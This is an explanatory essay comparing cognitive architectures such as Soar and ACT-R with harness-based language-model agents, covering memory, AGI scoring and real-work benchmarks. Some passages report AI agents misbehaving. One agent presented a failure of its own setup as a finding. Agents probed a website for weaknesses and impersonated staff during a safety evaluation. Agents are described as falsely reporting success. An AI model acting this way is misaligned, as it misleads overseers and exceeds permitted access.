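# Cognitive architectures as an alternative to agents built around language models

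## What cognitive architectures and language-model agents are

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a mind. It has memories, processes that work on them, and control rules that determine what happens next, all of which stay the same across tasks. Most architectures follow some theory of human cognition. Psychologists use them to model how people think, while artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them to build agents, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest architectures still in wide use.

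A language-model agent is a newer kind of system in which a program calls a large language model (LLM) in a loop, and the model's replies determine most of what happens next. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. An LLM is a neural network trained to continue text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeated sampling from those probabilities produces a reply.

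Some researchers argue that language-model agents lack, or only imitate, functions that a cognitive architecture has by design, such as separate memories or a part that monitors the rest. On this view, an architecture would supply these functions in a form that people can inspect and correct. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of what each kind of system does at each step, which a small household task can show. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) had a simulated kitchen robot find an egg.

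### A language-model agent looks for an egg

The loop starts with a prompt, the text that a program assembles for the model. The robot's prompt would contain the instruction to find an egg, a description of what the camera shows, and a list of tools. A tool is an action that the model can request by name, such as moving to a place, opening a door or picking something up. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a tool request or a final message to the user.

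Suppose the reply is a request to move to the fridge. The program drives the robot there, adds the result (the observation) to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The next two replies might be requests to open the fridge and then to pick up the egg. The loop ends when a reply contains a message and no tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same sequence in a commercial product. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md. The model first requests a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt, and the exchange continues until the model returns a message that the diagram is in the file. Codex resends the history with every call, so each new prompt contains all of the previous one.

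That history must fit within the model's context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. One of those items is encrypted, so the user cannot read everything Codex has carried forward.

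The usual name for the software around the model is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, is stricter and requires four elements:

- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation;
- tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself;
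- management of what enters and leaves the context window;
- at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

The last of these matters because a model may generate a false report of success, and Macedo considers a polite instruction in the prompt the weakest protection against such reports. In the kitchen, a better control would be a few lines of ordinary code that check the gripper's sensor before the harness accepts the message that the robot has the egg.

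The knowledge that eggs are usually in the fridge, however, is somewhere in the model's billions of numerical parameters, not in the harness. If the robot searches the oven first, the trajectory (the full record of model calls, actions and observations) will show the mistake, perhaps with some written reasoning. A developer can reword the prompt or add a check, but there is no single rule about eggs to correct.

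### The same search in a cognitive architecture

In most of the classic architectures, knowledge of how to act takes the form of production rules. A production rule has a condition and an action, and it acts when its condition matches the current situation. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reproduce an early example by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat made of four rules (temperatures in Fahrenheit):

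- if the temperature is between 70° and 72°, stop;
- if it is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater;
- if it is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace;
- if it is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

On a freezing day with the furnace off, the second and third rules both match, so an agent needs more than rules. An architecture provides a way to decide which rule takes effect, along with the memories that the rules read and change.

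*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains how Soar does this. Working memory holds what the agent is dealing with now. For our robot, that would be the goal of finding an egg, the objects in view, and the fact that the gripper is empty. Long-term memory has three parts. Procedural memory contains the rules, and semantic memory contains facts, such as a map of the kitchen or the usual place for eggs. Episodic memory contains past events. Soar automatically adds a snapshot to it at the end of every decision, so the robot could look up where it last saw an egg.

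Soar then runs a decision cycle, over and over:

1. Input. New perceptions, and anything just retrieved from long-term memory, enter working memory.
2. Proposal and evaluation. All rules that match fire in parallel. Some draw simple conclusions, for example that an object within eight inches is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, which is Soar's term for candidate actions: here, one operator for each place that the robot has not yet searched. A third group states preferences among the operators, for example that places where people commonly store the object are better than the rest.
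3. Selection. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Application. Further rules carry the operator out, in this case by writing a command to move to the fridge.
5. Output. Soar sends the command to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

To bring the fact about eggs into working memory, an earlier operator has to place a cue, a partial description of the fact, in a part of working memory reserved for that purpose. Semantic memory then returns the best match. Proposals are temporary. If someone steps in front of the robot, the rule that proposed moving forward no longer matches, and Soar withdraws the proposal. When the preferences don't determine which operator to choose, Soar registers an impasse and treats resolving it as a separate problem.

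If this robot went to the oven first, a developer could find the rule that proposed the oven and the preference that favoured it, and change either one. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) lists this direct inspection, along with the ability to trace reasoning as it happens, among the advantages of these architectures. However, somebody must first supply the rules, the facts, and a perception system that turns camera images into symbols like "fridge". According to Zhu and Simmons, almost all earlier work used hand-written initial rules, which confined it to simple settings such as toy blocks and psychology experiments. That may be a little harsh, since Soar has also run robots and large military simulations, but the need to write knowledge by hand did limit progress. Sumers and colleagues say cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI partly for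 this reason and partly because they work only in domains that logical statements can describe.

### From Newell to the Common Model

Production rules are older than AI. The logician Emil Post used them in 1943 to study what formal systems can derive, and Allen Newell later adopted them to describe how people solve problems. Newell came to think that good experiments and piecemeal theories would not be enough to understand the mind. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he called for single theories that cover memory, learning, perception and decision, and that a computer can run.

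*Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version of Soar to 1982 and names John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom as its creators. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, grew out of research on human memory and selects one rule at a time, partly by how useful that rule has been. CLARION, developed by Ron Sun, pairs explicit rules with habits learned through practice, and each level can train the other. In LIDA, developed by Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, many small processes compete for a limited workspace, and the system broadcasts the winning content to all its memory and action processes.

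By 2017 there were hundreds of architectures, and Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to write down what the leading ones shared. They called the result the Standard Model of the Mind, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, motor action, working memory, procedural memory, and a declarative memory for facts and experiences. Nearly everything passes through working memory. Procedural memory can read and change all of working memory, while declarative memory can access only a reserved segment of it, where it receives cues and returns what it finds. Sixteen further assumptions describe how the components operate. The model has no separate module for planning, language or self-monitoring, which are supposed to arise from long sequences of simple cycles.

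*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the Common Model as abstract and deliberately incomplete, since it includes only what the community agrees is necessary for humanlike cognition. Nobody can run it as a program. Researchers are still proposing extensions. For example, *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) would add one module for emotion and another for metacognitive assessment, which means judging the system's own state and progress.

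It is debatable how much the agreement proves. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and challenge the standard of evidence behind the claim of convergence, though they allow that both problems may be soluble. The second objection has some force, because the model drew on three architectures, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, and Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma. Designs with a shared ancestry would resemble each other somewhat even if the theory behind them were wrong.

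### A theory of the mind and a design for an agent

The Common Model also has support from outside the community's own designs. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites an analysis of brain scans from 200 people doing seven tasks, in which the patterns of activity across brain areas were consistent with the model's components and their connections. This evidence is about people and does not show that a robot or software agent with the same components will be reliable. The aims of modelling human cognition and building reliable agents can conflict.

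ACT-R gives each stored fact an activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. Facts with low activation are slower and harder to retrieve. This explains human forgetting well, but it could be a serious defect in a kitchen robot that needs to recall an egg allergy somebody mentioned once, a year ago.

Laird describes the same tension in working memory in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). He explains that ACT-R restricts working memory to a fixed set of small buffers because its main purpose is to model people, and that developers who use it for practical applications end up adding buffers for the task. Soar, whose main purpose is to build agents, has no such limit. This makes complex agents easier to develop, but Soar is less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory. An engineer may therefore borrow from a theory of the mind and depart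 from it wherever the task requires, but must then show by testing or proof that the design works, as with any other software.

### Three design positions

Language models changed this debate because they contain much of the everyday knowledge that developers of cognitive architectures used to write by hand. A designer now has three broad options, which differ mainly in what selects the next action.

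| Design position | What selects the next action | What the language model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An architecture without a language model | A fixed procedure that works on rules | Nothing | The Soar robots that Laird describes |
| An architecture that directs a language model | A fixed procedure that works on rules | Supplies facts, suggestions or new rules when needed | The kitchen robot of Zhu and Simmons |
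| A language model that directs borrowed parts | The language model, in a loop run by the harness | Reads, reasons and chooses actions | Agents on the plan of Sumers and colleagues |

The first position keeps everything open to inspection and leaves the problem of hand-written knowledge where it was.

In the second, the architecture controls the system and uses the language model for advice. *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products and explains its choices, runs on Soar and consults a language model only when Soar's own knowledge cannot settle a decision. *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2023) gives two reasons for this arrangement: the workings of an architecture are transparent while those of a language model are not, and an architecture reproduces mechanisms of human cognition while a language model only produces humanlike language.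 The second reason matters little to an engineer, for the reasons given above. The first is stronger, but it applies only to the rules, not to their source. Zhu and Simmons give an example of a rule that a language model might write for moving an object to a new place. The rule has the robot pick up the object whenever it is in view and the gripper is empty, so the robot would pick it up again after putting it in the right place. Anyone who reads the rule can see the missing condition, but a person or a program still has to check for such errors.

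The third position keeps the language model in control of the agent and adds memories, action types or a planning procedure taken from cognitive science. Sumers and colleagues set out a general plan for such agents, called CoALA. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that templates from older research are easier to interpret than arbitrary designs and that decades of work have already shown which templates suit which problems. It opposes one alternative, letting language models discover agent designs automatically.

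In practice, the boundary between the third position and an ordinary language-model agent is blurred. Codex has a tool for updating a plan and a procedure for condensing its history, and both resemble parts of a cognitive architecture, whether or not their developers had one in mind. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten historical architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised modern systems. They found that modern agents already have much of what the old architectures had, often because developers arrived at similar solutions independently, but that control mechanisms have carried over unevenly. They also warn against comparing systems by label, because a component called "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store or the text now in the context window, and each fails differently.

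## Judging the claim that language-model agents lack parts of cognition

The kitchen robot showed how the two kinds of system differ in construction. Whether that difference is a reason to prefer a cognitive architecture depends on an argument with four premises:

1. An agent needs memory, planning and self-monitoring to behave dependably. Self-monitoring means tracking one's own knowledge and progress and using the result to change what one does.
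2. Language-model agents lack these functions or only imitate them.
3. Larger models and more training will not supply them.
4. A cognitive architecture would supply them, in a form that people can inspect and correct.

People who accept one of the claim's premises often reject another. Some researchers who do not work on architectures also support the view that dependable behaviour needs all these functions. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that abilities depend on each other, so the weakest one limits the whole system. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that an ability should count only if it persists from one session to the next. He also supports the charge of imitation, since he thinks many current models use huge context windows or outside databases to "fake persistence".

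The premise about training has less support. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) mentions that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects models to need more fundamental advances, but his point is about understanding how the physical world behaves, not about memory or self-monitoring. The claim that an architecture would fill the gap comes mainly from architecture researchers, including the developers of the neuro-symbolic designs described earlier, who value human-readable rules.

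The argument also leaves out the harness. An agent is a model plus a harness, so even if larger models will not supply the parts of cognition that agents lack, developers might supply them by changing the harness.

### The score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies what language models lack. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on test results. The paper weights ten broad abilities equally and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. It tests each ability separately because a system may complete a broad task by using a strength to get around a weakness.

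| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storage, which here means acquiring new information and keeping it. The tasks include remembering the gist of a story, carrying out a learned procedure when given its name, and applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder.

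The table supports the claim that something is missing in memory, but it offers much less evidence about planning and self-monitoring. Planning has no row of its own. It is one of five skills under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Self-monitoring is not among the ten abilities, and the closest item, avoiding made-up answers, falls under memory retrieval. The low score for working memory is also easy to misread, because according to Khoja and Hiscott, the models lost those points on images and sound, while current models match or far exceed people on text.

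These figures are out of date. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and several generations of models have followed. The total of 57% is therefore weak evidence about an agent built today.

### How much one missing ability should count

GPT-5's total score of 57% makes it look more than halfway to general intelligence, although it cannot retain anything new. Critics of the score have focused on this mismatch.

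Suppose an agent scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 81, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 0. High scores make up for a low one much less in a geometric mean than in an arithmetic mean.

Fourati does not choose between them. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores:

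M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7. The 58 is Fourati's figure for GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point above the published total.

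The measure is too sensitive to small changes near zero. In the example above, raising the tenth score from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to about 57, while the arithmetic mean hardly moves. Fourati replaces every zero with a very small positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0, but a different small number would have produced a different score. As outside support, he points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. With so few models and with percentages that measure different things, that could easily be a coincidence.

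Reynolds objects to the equal weights. He argues that retaining nothing should count against a system more than being slow, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and partly on which abilities the others depend on. Despite his argument about retention, his sample weights lower memory storage from 10% to 7% and raise reasoning to 14%. Applied to GPT-5's published scores, they raise its total from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and open to revision. His second proposal, which is more useful for judging an agent, is to teach a system something, close the session, wait, and test it again without outside support. This would reveal when an ability does not last, as when a model scores 70% on reasoning one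 day and 30% on similar problems the next.

How much a missing ability matters depends on the job. An agent that fixes a software bug in an afternoon loses little if it cannot learn over months. A household robot that has to remember someone's egg allergy could be dangerous without that ability, even if its average score across abilities were high.

### What a harness can supply

Most developers of language-model agents would answer that the model does not have to do everything. Memory in Codex is an example. OpenAI acknowledges that each time Codex compacts a long history, it may lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method, in which the model can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows. If the notes omit a test result, Astra can still look it up in the old messages and tool outputs.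 OpenAI first offered this as an experimental setting and planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The method addresses long working sessions, a narrower problem than learning over months, but it works without changing the model's parameters.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra, using an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. MindStudio, a software vendor, considers the adapter defensible because products such as Codex may also preserve reasoning in ordinary use. But it objects that OpenAI's chart compared this result with those of older models run under less favourable conditions. The score therefore reflects Astra and the adapter together, and does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, called the result a real step change in interactive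 reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

Reynolds would ask whether any such aid extends what the agent can do or merely replaces an ability the agent lacks. His example is a model that answers well with a database attached and makes things up without one. In his view, the good score measured the database. That is fair for assessing the model, but a person who uses the agent gets the database too, and will care more about whether it is ever missing, out of date or wrong.

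### What training can supply

Khoja and Hiscott argue that the models themselves will improve. Khoja defends language models here despite having co-written the AGI definition that reported the zero. The article sorts future advances into ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

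On this account, about three quarters of GPT-5's missing points probably need only ordinary work. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of remembering one's position in a space, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7% between the same two models. GPT-5 still invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions. Anthropic's models invented answers much less often, which suggests the problem is tractable.

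Memory storage is the exception, because a model's parameters stay fixed after training. Khoja and Hiscott expect that a solution will take a breakthrough, but they doubt it will require a new paradigm. They cite an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to update the model's parameters while it is in use. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% on the AGI definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

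Both sides therefore agree that making models bigger will not be enough for memory, but they disagree about what should come next. If updating parameters works, the agent will remember without a cognitive architecture, but its memories will be spread over billions of numbers, and finding and correcting one will be no easier. The demand for inspection would therefore remain even if the demand for memory were met.

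### Two objections to the human template

Another answer is that an agent may do the same job as a part of the human mind without having a similar part. People hold a handful of items in mind and keep the rest in a separate store. An agent with a very large context window and a searchable log divides the work differently. If it still applies a correction its user made three weeks ago, the complaint that it only imitates memory has no practical consequence. The complaint matters when the imitation fails where real memory would work, for instance when the log grows too long to search well or when nobody told the agent what to write down. Reynolds's delayed test would help find such cases. This answer also applies to the AGI definition, whose ten abilities come from research on people. A system that thinks differently might need another ability that no human test covers.

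The last reply is that architectures have gaps of their own. By design, a Soar agent has the lasting stores of facts and events that GPT-5 lacked, but it would fail most of the table's questions on general knowledge, reading and writing unless somebody first supplied the knowledge and language skills. Architectures have had memories and decision cycles for decades without approaching the range of tasks that language models now handle. This is a strong objection to an architecture on its own, but it has little force against an architecture that directs a language model, because that design can draw on the model's knowledge. This combined design, rather than Soar as it stood before language models, is the alternative worth comparing with a good harness.

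### What language-model agents had done by late 2026

The strongest evidence that these agents can plan is the work they have finished. An OpenAI system produced a proof of a major result about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the physics of nuclear forces. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Linford reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026). A research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in less than three days, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Linford described in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes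 trust* (2026). Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem is true, so the achievement was completing a very long piece of exact work.

Results from games and office software support the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which early choices constrain much later ones. At base difficulty, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs within six months. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He found that the remaining gaps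 are no longer simple errors and are therefore harder to describe.

A system without any working form of planning probably could not stay on task for 30 hours. The proofs are weaker evidence about self-monitoring, because Lean rejects every invalid step. With such a reliable checker, which most work lacks, the model does not need to detect its own mistakes.

### Epoch AI's test on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In early 2026 it explained the idea, which is to take tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. In the first attempt, by the researcher Anson Ho, the AI failed every task.

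In a larger round in October, six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

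Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have collected their points on the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Two of the failures were:

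- When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do.
- Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart with too much information in it. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one from the same request.

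Fable 5.1 clearly succeeded at one task, basic charting. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because the model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

On 17 November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models also fell short, with none of the six tested meeting Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capability, a measure that combines many benchmarks.

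The test is small, and one organisation both set the tasks and graded them. Still, it resembles ordinary employment much more than a mathematics problem does, and a related experiment had a similar outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human method's gains, though the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

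### Is the lack in the model or in the whole system?

Astra's mistake with the token budget looks like a failure of self-monitoring, since nothing prompted it to check whether its own setup had caused the missing answers. But a cognitive architecture would not necessarily have prevented it. A few lines in the harness or a production rule in an architecture could stop any experiment in which more than, say, 5% of runs come back empty. Either way, somebody would have to anticipate the problem, or the system would need a general way to detect suspicious results. Epoch's test did not include an architecture that might have shown this ability. The cluttered chart seems to be a failure of taste, which none of the three functions in the argument obviously covers.

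A developer can often find out why an agent lacks an ability by changing one part at a time. If an agent forgets a user's correction, the developer can first check whether the harness stored it and put it back in the prompt. If it didn't, the harness needs fixing, since a larger model would not have had the correction either. More storage will not help if the correction was in the prompt and the model failed to use it. Running the same task with a different model in the same harness, and then with the original model in a different harness, gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Published scores seldom allow this comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the abilities of a model, Epoch measured a model with a workspace and tools, and OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result depends on an adapter. A model that scores zero on memory in a test of its own abilities could still be part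 of a finished product with decent memory.

Memory, planning and self-monitoring also do not guarantee good conduct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another company's safety evaluation. The agents obtained no private data. An agent with better memory and planning might have been more successful.

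Any assessment of how easily people can inspect an agent should also cover the whole system. A harness may give an agent a memory that people cannot read. For example, when Codex compacts a conversation, part of what it carries forward is encrypted. Plain text notes or a table of facts would be easier to correct, with or without a cognitive architecture.

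## Giving an agent a memory that stays correct

GPT-5's zero for memory storage was a score for a model on its own. A finished agent does have a memory, because its harness supplies one, usually in four forms:

- the context window, which holds recent messages and tool results word for word;
- a summary, which replaces the older part of the conversation when the window fills up;
- notes, which the agent writes to files and can read in a later session;
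- a searchable store, from which the harness retrieves the passages most similar to the current request and adds them to the prompt.

Suppose a user tells the kitchen robot in March that the eggs are in the fridge, and in May complains about having to go down to the pantry for eggs. If both sentences are still in the context window, nothing marks the first as out of date. A summary may omit the complaint as small talk. If the robot keeps notes, it may never record the complaint, or it may add a new note and leave the old one in place.

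Retrieval can also return outdated information. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who asks an agent for their best time over five kilometres. An early message gave the time as 27:12, and a later one mentioned 25:50 only in passing. A retrieval system typically returns 27:12, because that message looks more like the question. Similarity depends on a passage's topic, which an outdated statement shares with its replacement.

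If the search returns both the old and the new value, the model has to choose between them. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of memory in agents that use tools, found that agents given both values averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one. Their prompts contained no dates or sources that could have shown which value to use.

### How ACT-R ranks what it remembers

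ACT-R ranks stored facts by their activation, on the idea that past use predicts future need. The main part of a fact's activation is its base-level activation, B:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times in seconds since each use of the fact, and d is a decay rate that modellers normally set to 0.5. With that value, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age.

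Suppose an agent used a fact 100, 400 and 900 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 1/10, 1/20 and 1/30, which add up to 0.183, and the fact's activation is the natural logarithm of that sum, about −1.70. A second fact, used only once but just 25 seconds ago, has a sum of 1/5 and an activation of −1.61, so it ranks slightly higher. If the agent uses neither fact for the next 1,100 seconds, the first will rank higher.

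| Past uses of the fact | Activation now | Activation 1,100 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 400 and 900 seconds ago | −1.70 | −2.56 |
| 25 seconds ago | −1.61 | −3.51 |

Each use of a memory loses most of its value quickly, then fades slowly. The formula therefore favours recently used memories in the short run and regularly needed ones in the long run.

The current situation matters too. Items in working memory pass some activation to the facts linked to them, which ACT-R researchers call spreading activation. The total is

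A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + noise

where W is the attention given to an item and S is the strength of its link to the fact. A link weakens as the item becomes connected to more facts: S is a fixed maximum minus the logarithm of the number of connected facts. With a maximum of 2 and three known facts about eggs, the word "egg" adds 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90, to each of them if it has all the attention.

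ACT-R retrieves the matching fact with the highest activation, if that activation exceeds a threshold. Retrieval takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F is a scaling factor that modellers fit to data. With F at one second and no added activation from context, the two facts in the table take 5.5 and 5 seconds to retrieve now, but 13 and 34 seconds later. If the threshold is −3, the second fact's activation is below it at that point. Because activation is noisy, either fact might still be recalled or missed. At a typical noise setting of 0.4, the agent would then recall the first fact about 75% of the time and the second about 22%.

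Fan and Lan point out that a searchable store and ACT-R's memory may both supply past information but differ in decay, speed and how memories compete. They found no modern agent in their review that linked activation to both retrieval time and the usefulness of actions, as ACT-R does. They treat the idea that this combination would improve an agent as a hypothesis to test. An engineer has little reason to deliberately slow retrieval, but low activation could be a useful warning that the agent is relying on a memory it has rarely needed.

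### A false fact can outrank its correction

These equations don't represent whether a fact is true. Suppose the robot has used "the eggs are in the fridge" five times, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 seconds ago, and stored the correction "the eggs are in the pantry" 50 seconds ago. The false fact has an activation of −1.13, higher than the correction's −1.96. Spreading activation does not help, since both facts are about eggs and receive the same boost. Waiting makes the problem worse. After an hour without further use, the gap grows from 0.83 to 1.58, because the correction's only advantage was being more recent, and that matters less as both facts age.

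In practice the gap would probably grow faster, because each retrieval of the false fact counts as another use and makes the next retrieval more likely. This describes people reasonably well, since they keep giving an old phone number after learning the new one. In an agent it is a defect, so activation should only rank facts that some other process has already accepted as current.

Language-model agents that learn from their own past attempts can fall into a similar loop. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyses agents that store each attempt with a grade and reuse the best ones as examples. Outside a laboratory there is often no answer key, so the agent or a related model assigns the grade. A wrong solution that looks successful gets a high grade and becomes an example for later tasks. The paper therefore distinguishes the grade a memory received when it was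 stored, how useful the memory actually is, and how often the agent has reused it. An error in a frequently reused memory does more harm because the memory has had more influence.

### What Soar's separate memories protect

Soar's episodic, semantic and procedural memories change differently. Soar records episodes automatically, and the agent's own rules cannot rewrite them. The agent changes semantic memory deliberately, with a command that stores or replaces a fact. Chunking adds to procedural memory by turning the solution of an impasse into a new production rule.

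The separation lets the robot replace the fact that the eggs are in the fridge without losing the record that it saw them there in March. It can also go back and check whether it misheard the user. Its rule for fetching things still works after the change, provided the rule refers to "the usual place" of an object and not to the fridge. A sentence the robot reads on a carton does not become a rule just by entering working memory. In most language-model agents, by contrast, facts, instructions and records of events all reach the model as text in the same prompt.

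This protection has limits. A rule that the robot learned while the eggs were in the fridge may send it straight there without checking the new fact. When several facts match a cue equally well, Soar can use ACT-R's base-level activation to choose among them, and it then has the weakness just described. Separate stores also don't help the agent detect that something in the kitchen has moved.

A harness can provide much of the same separation. The system in *MoM* keeps one current value for each fact, which the agent reads directly. It also keeps every value that has been replaced and records where each value came from. A new observation triggers one of a few defined operations, such as accepting a new value, rejecting an old one as wrong, or revoking one. If two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing indicates which takes precedence, the system marks the room as contested and keeps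 both values until a later message resolves the conflict. A person can trace this history to see why the agent holds a value, or restore an earlier one.

Procedures need the same care as facts, because a poor one can make a capable model fail. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model solved none of eight related risk-assessment tasks with a general written procedure, but seven with a procedure selected for that group. In a data-repair group, the score rose from four of eight to all eight. The researchers selected each procedure using the same tasks on which they reported results, so the figures show how much a good procedure can help, but not how well an agent would find one for new tasks.

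### When facts change and nobody tells the agent

Most memory systems update when a message arrives. If someone edits a database directly, the agent receives no message, and its search keeps returning notes that the data no longer supports. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls this weakness trigger blindness. The paper criticises an earlier benchmark, WK-Drift, for giving the agent a description of each change, which removes the hardest part of the problem.

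Whether such a memory is worth having depends on how often the facts change. In an invented example, an agent with retrieval memory completes 80% of its tasks when its stored facts are right and 20% when they are out of date. Without memory, it completes 70% either way, because it looks everything up each time. Memory therefore raises the completion rate by 10 points when the facts are right and lowers it by 50 when they are out of date, so the agent would do better without it if more than one task in six involved a changed fact. A developer can measure the real rates and calculate the break-even point in the same way.

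An old value does harm when the agent acts on it without checking, so it is often better to store where to find the current value. A robot can store that the shopping list is on the fridge door and read the list each time. For facts that are slow or expensive to check, the harness could store the date of the last check and require another check before any action that is hard to undo.

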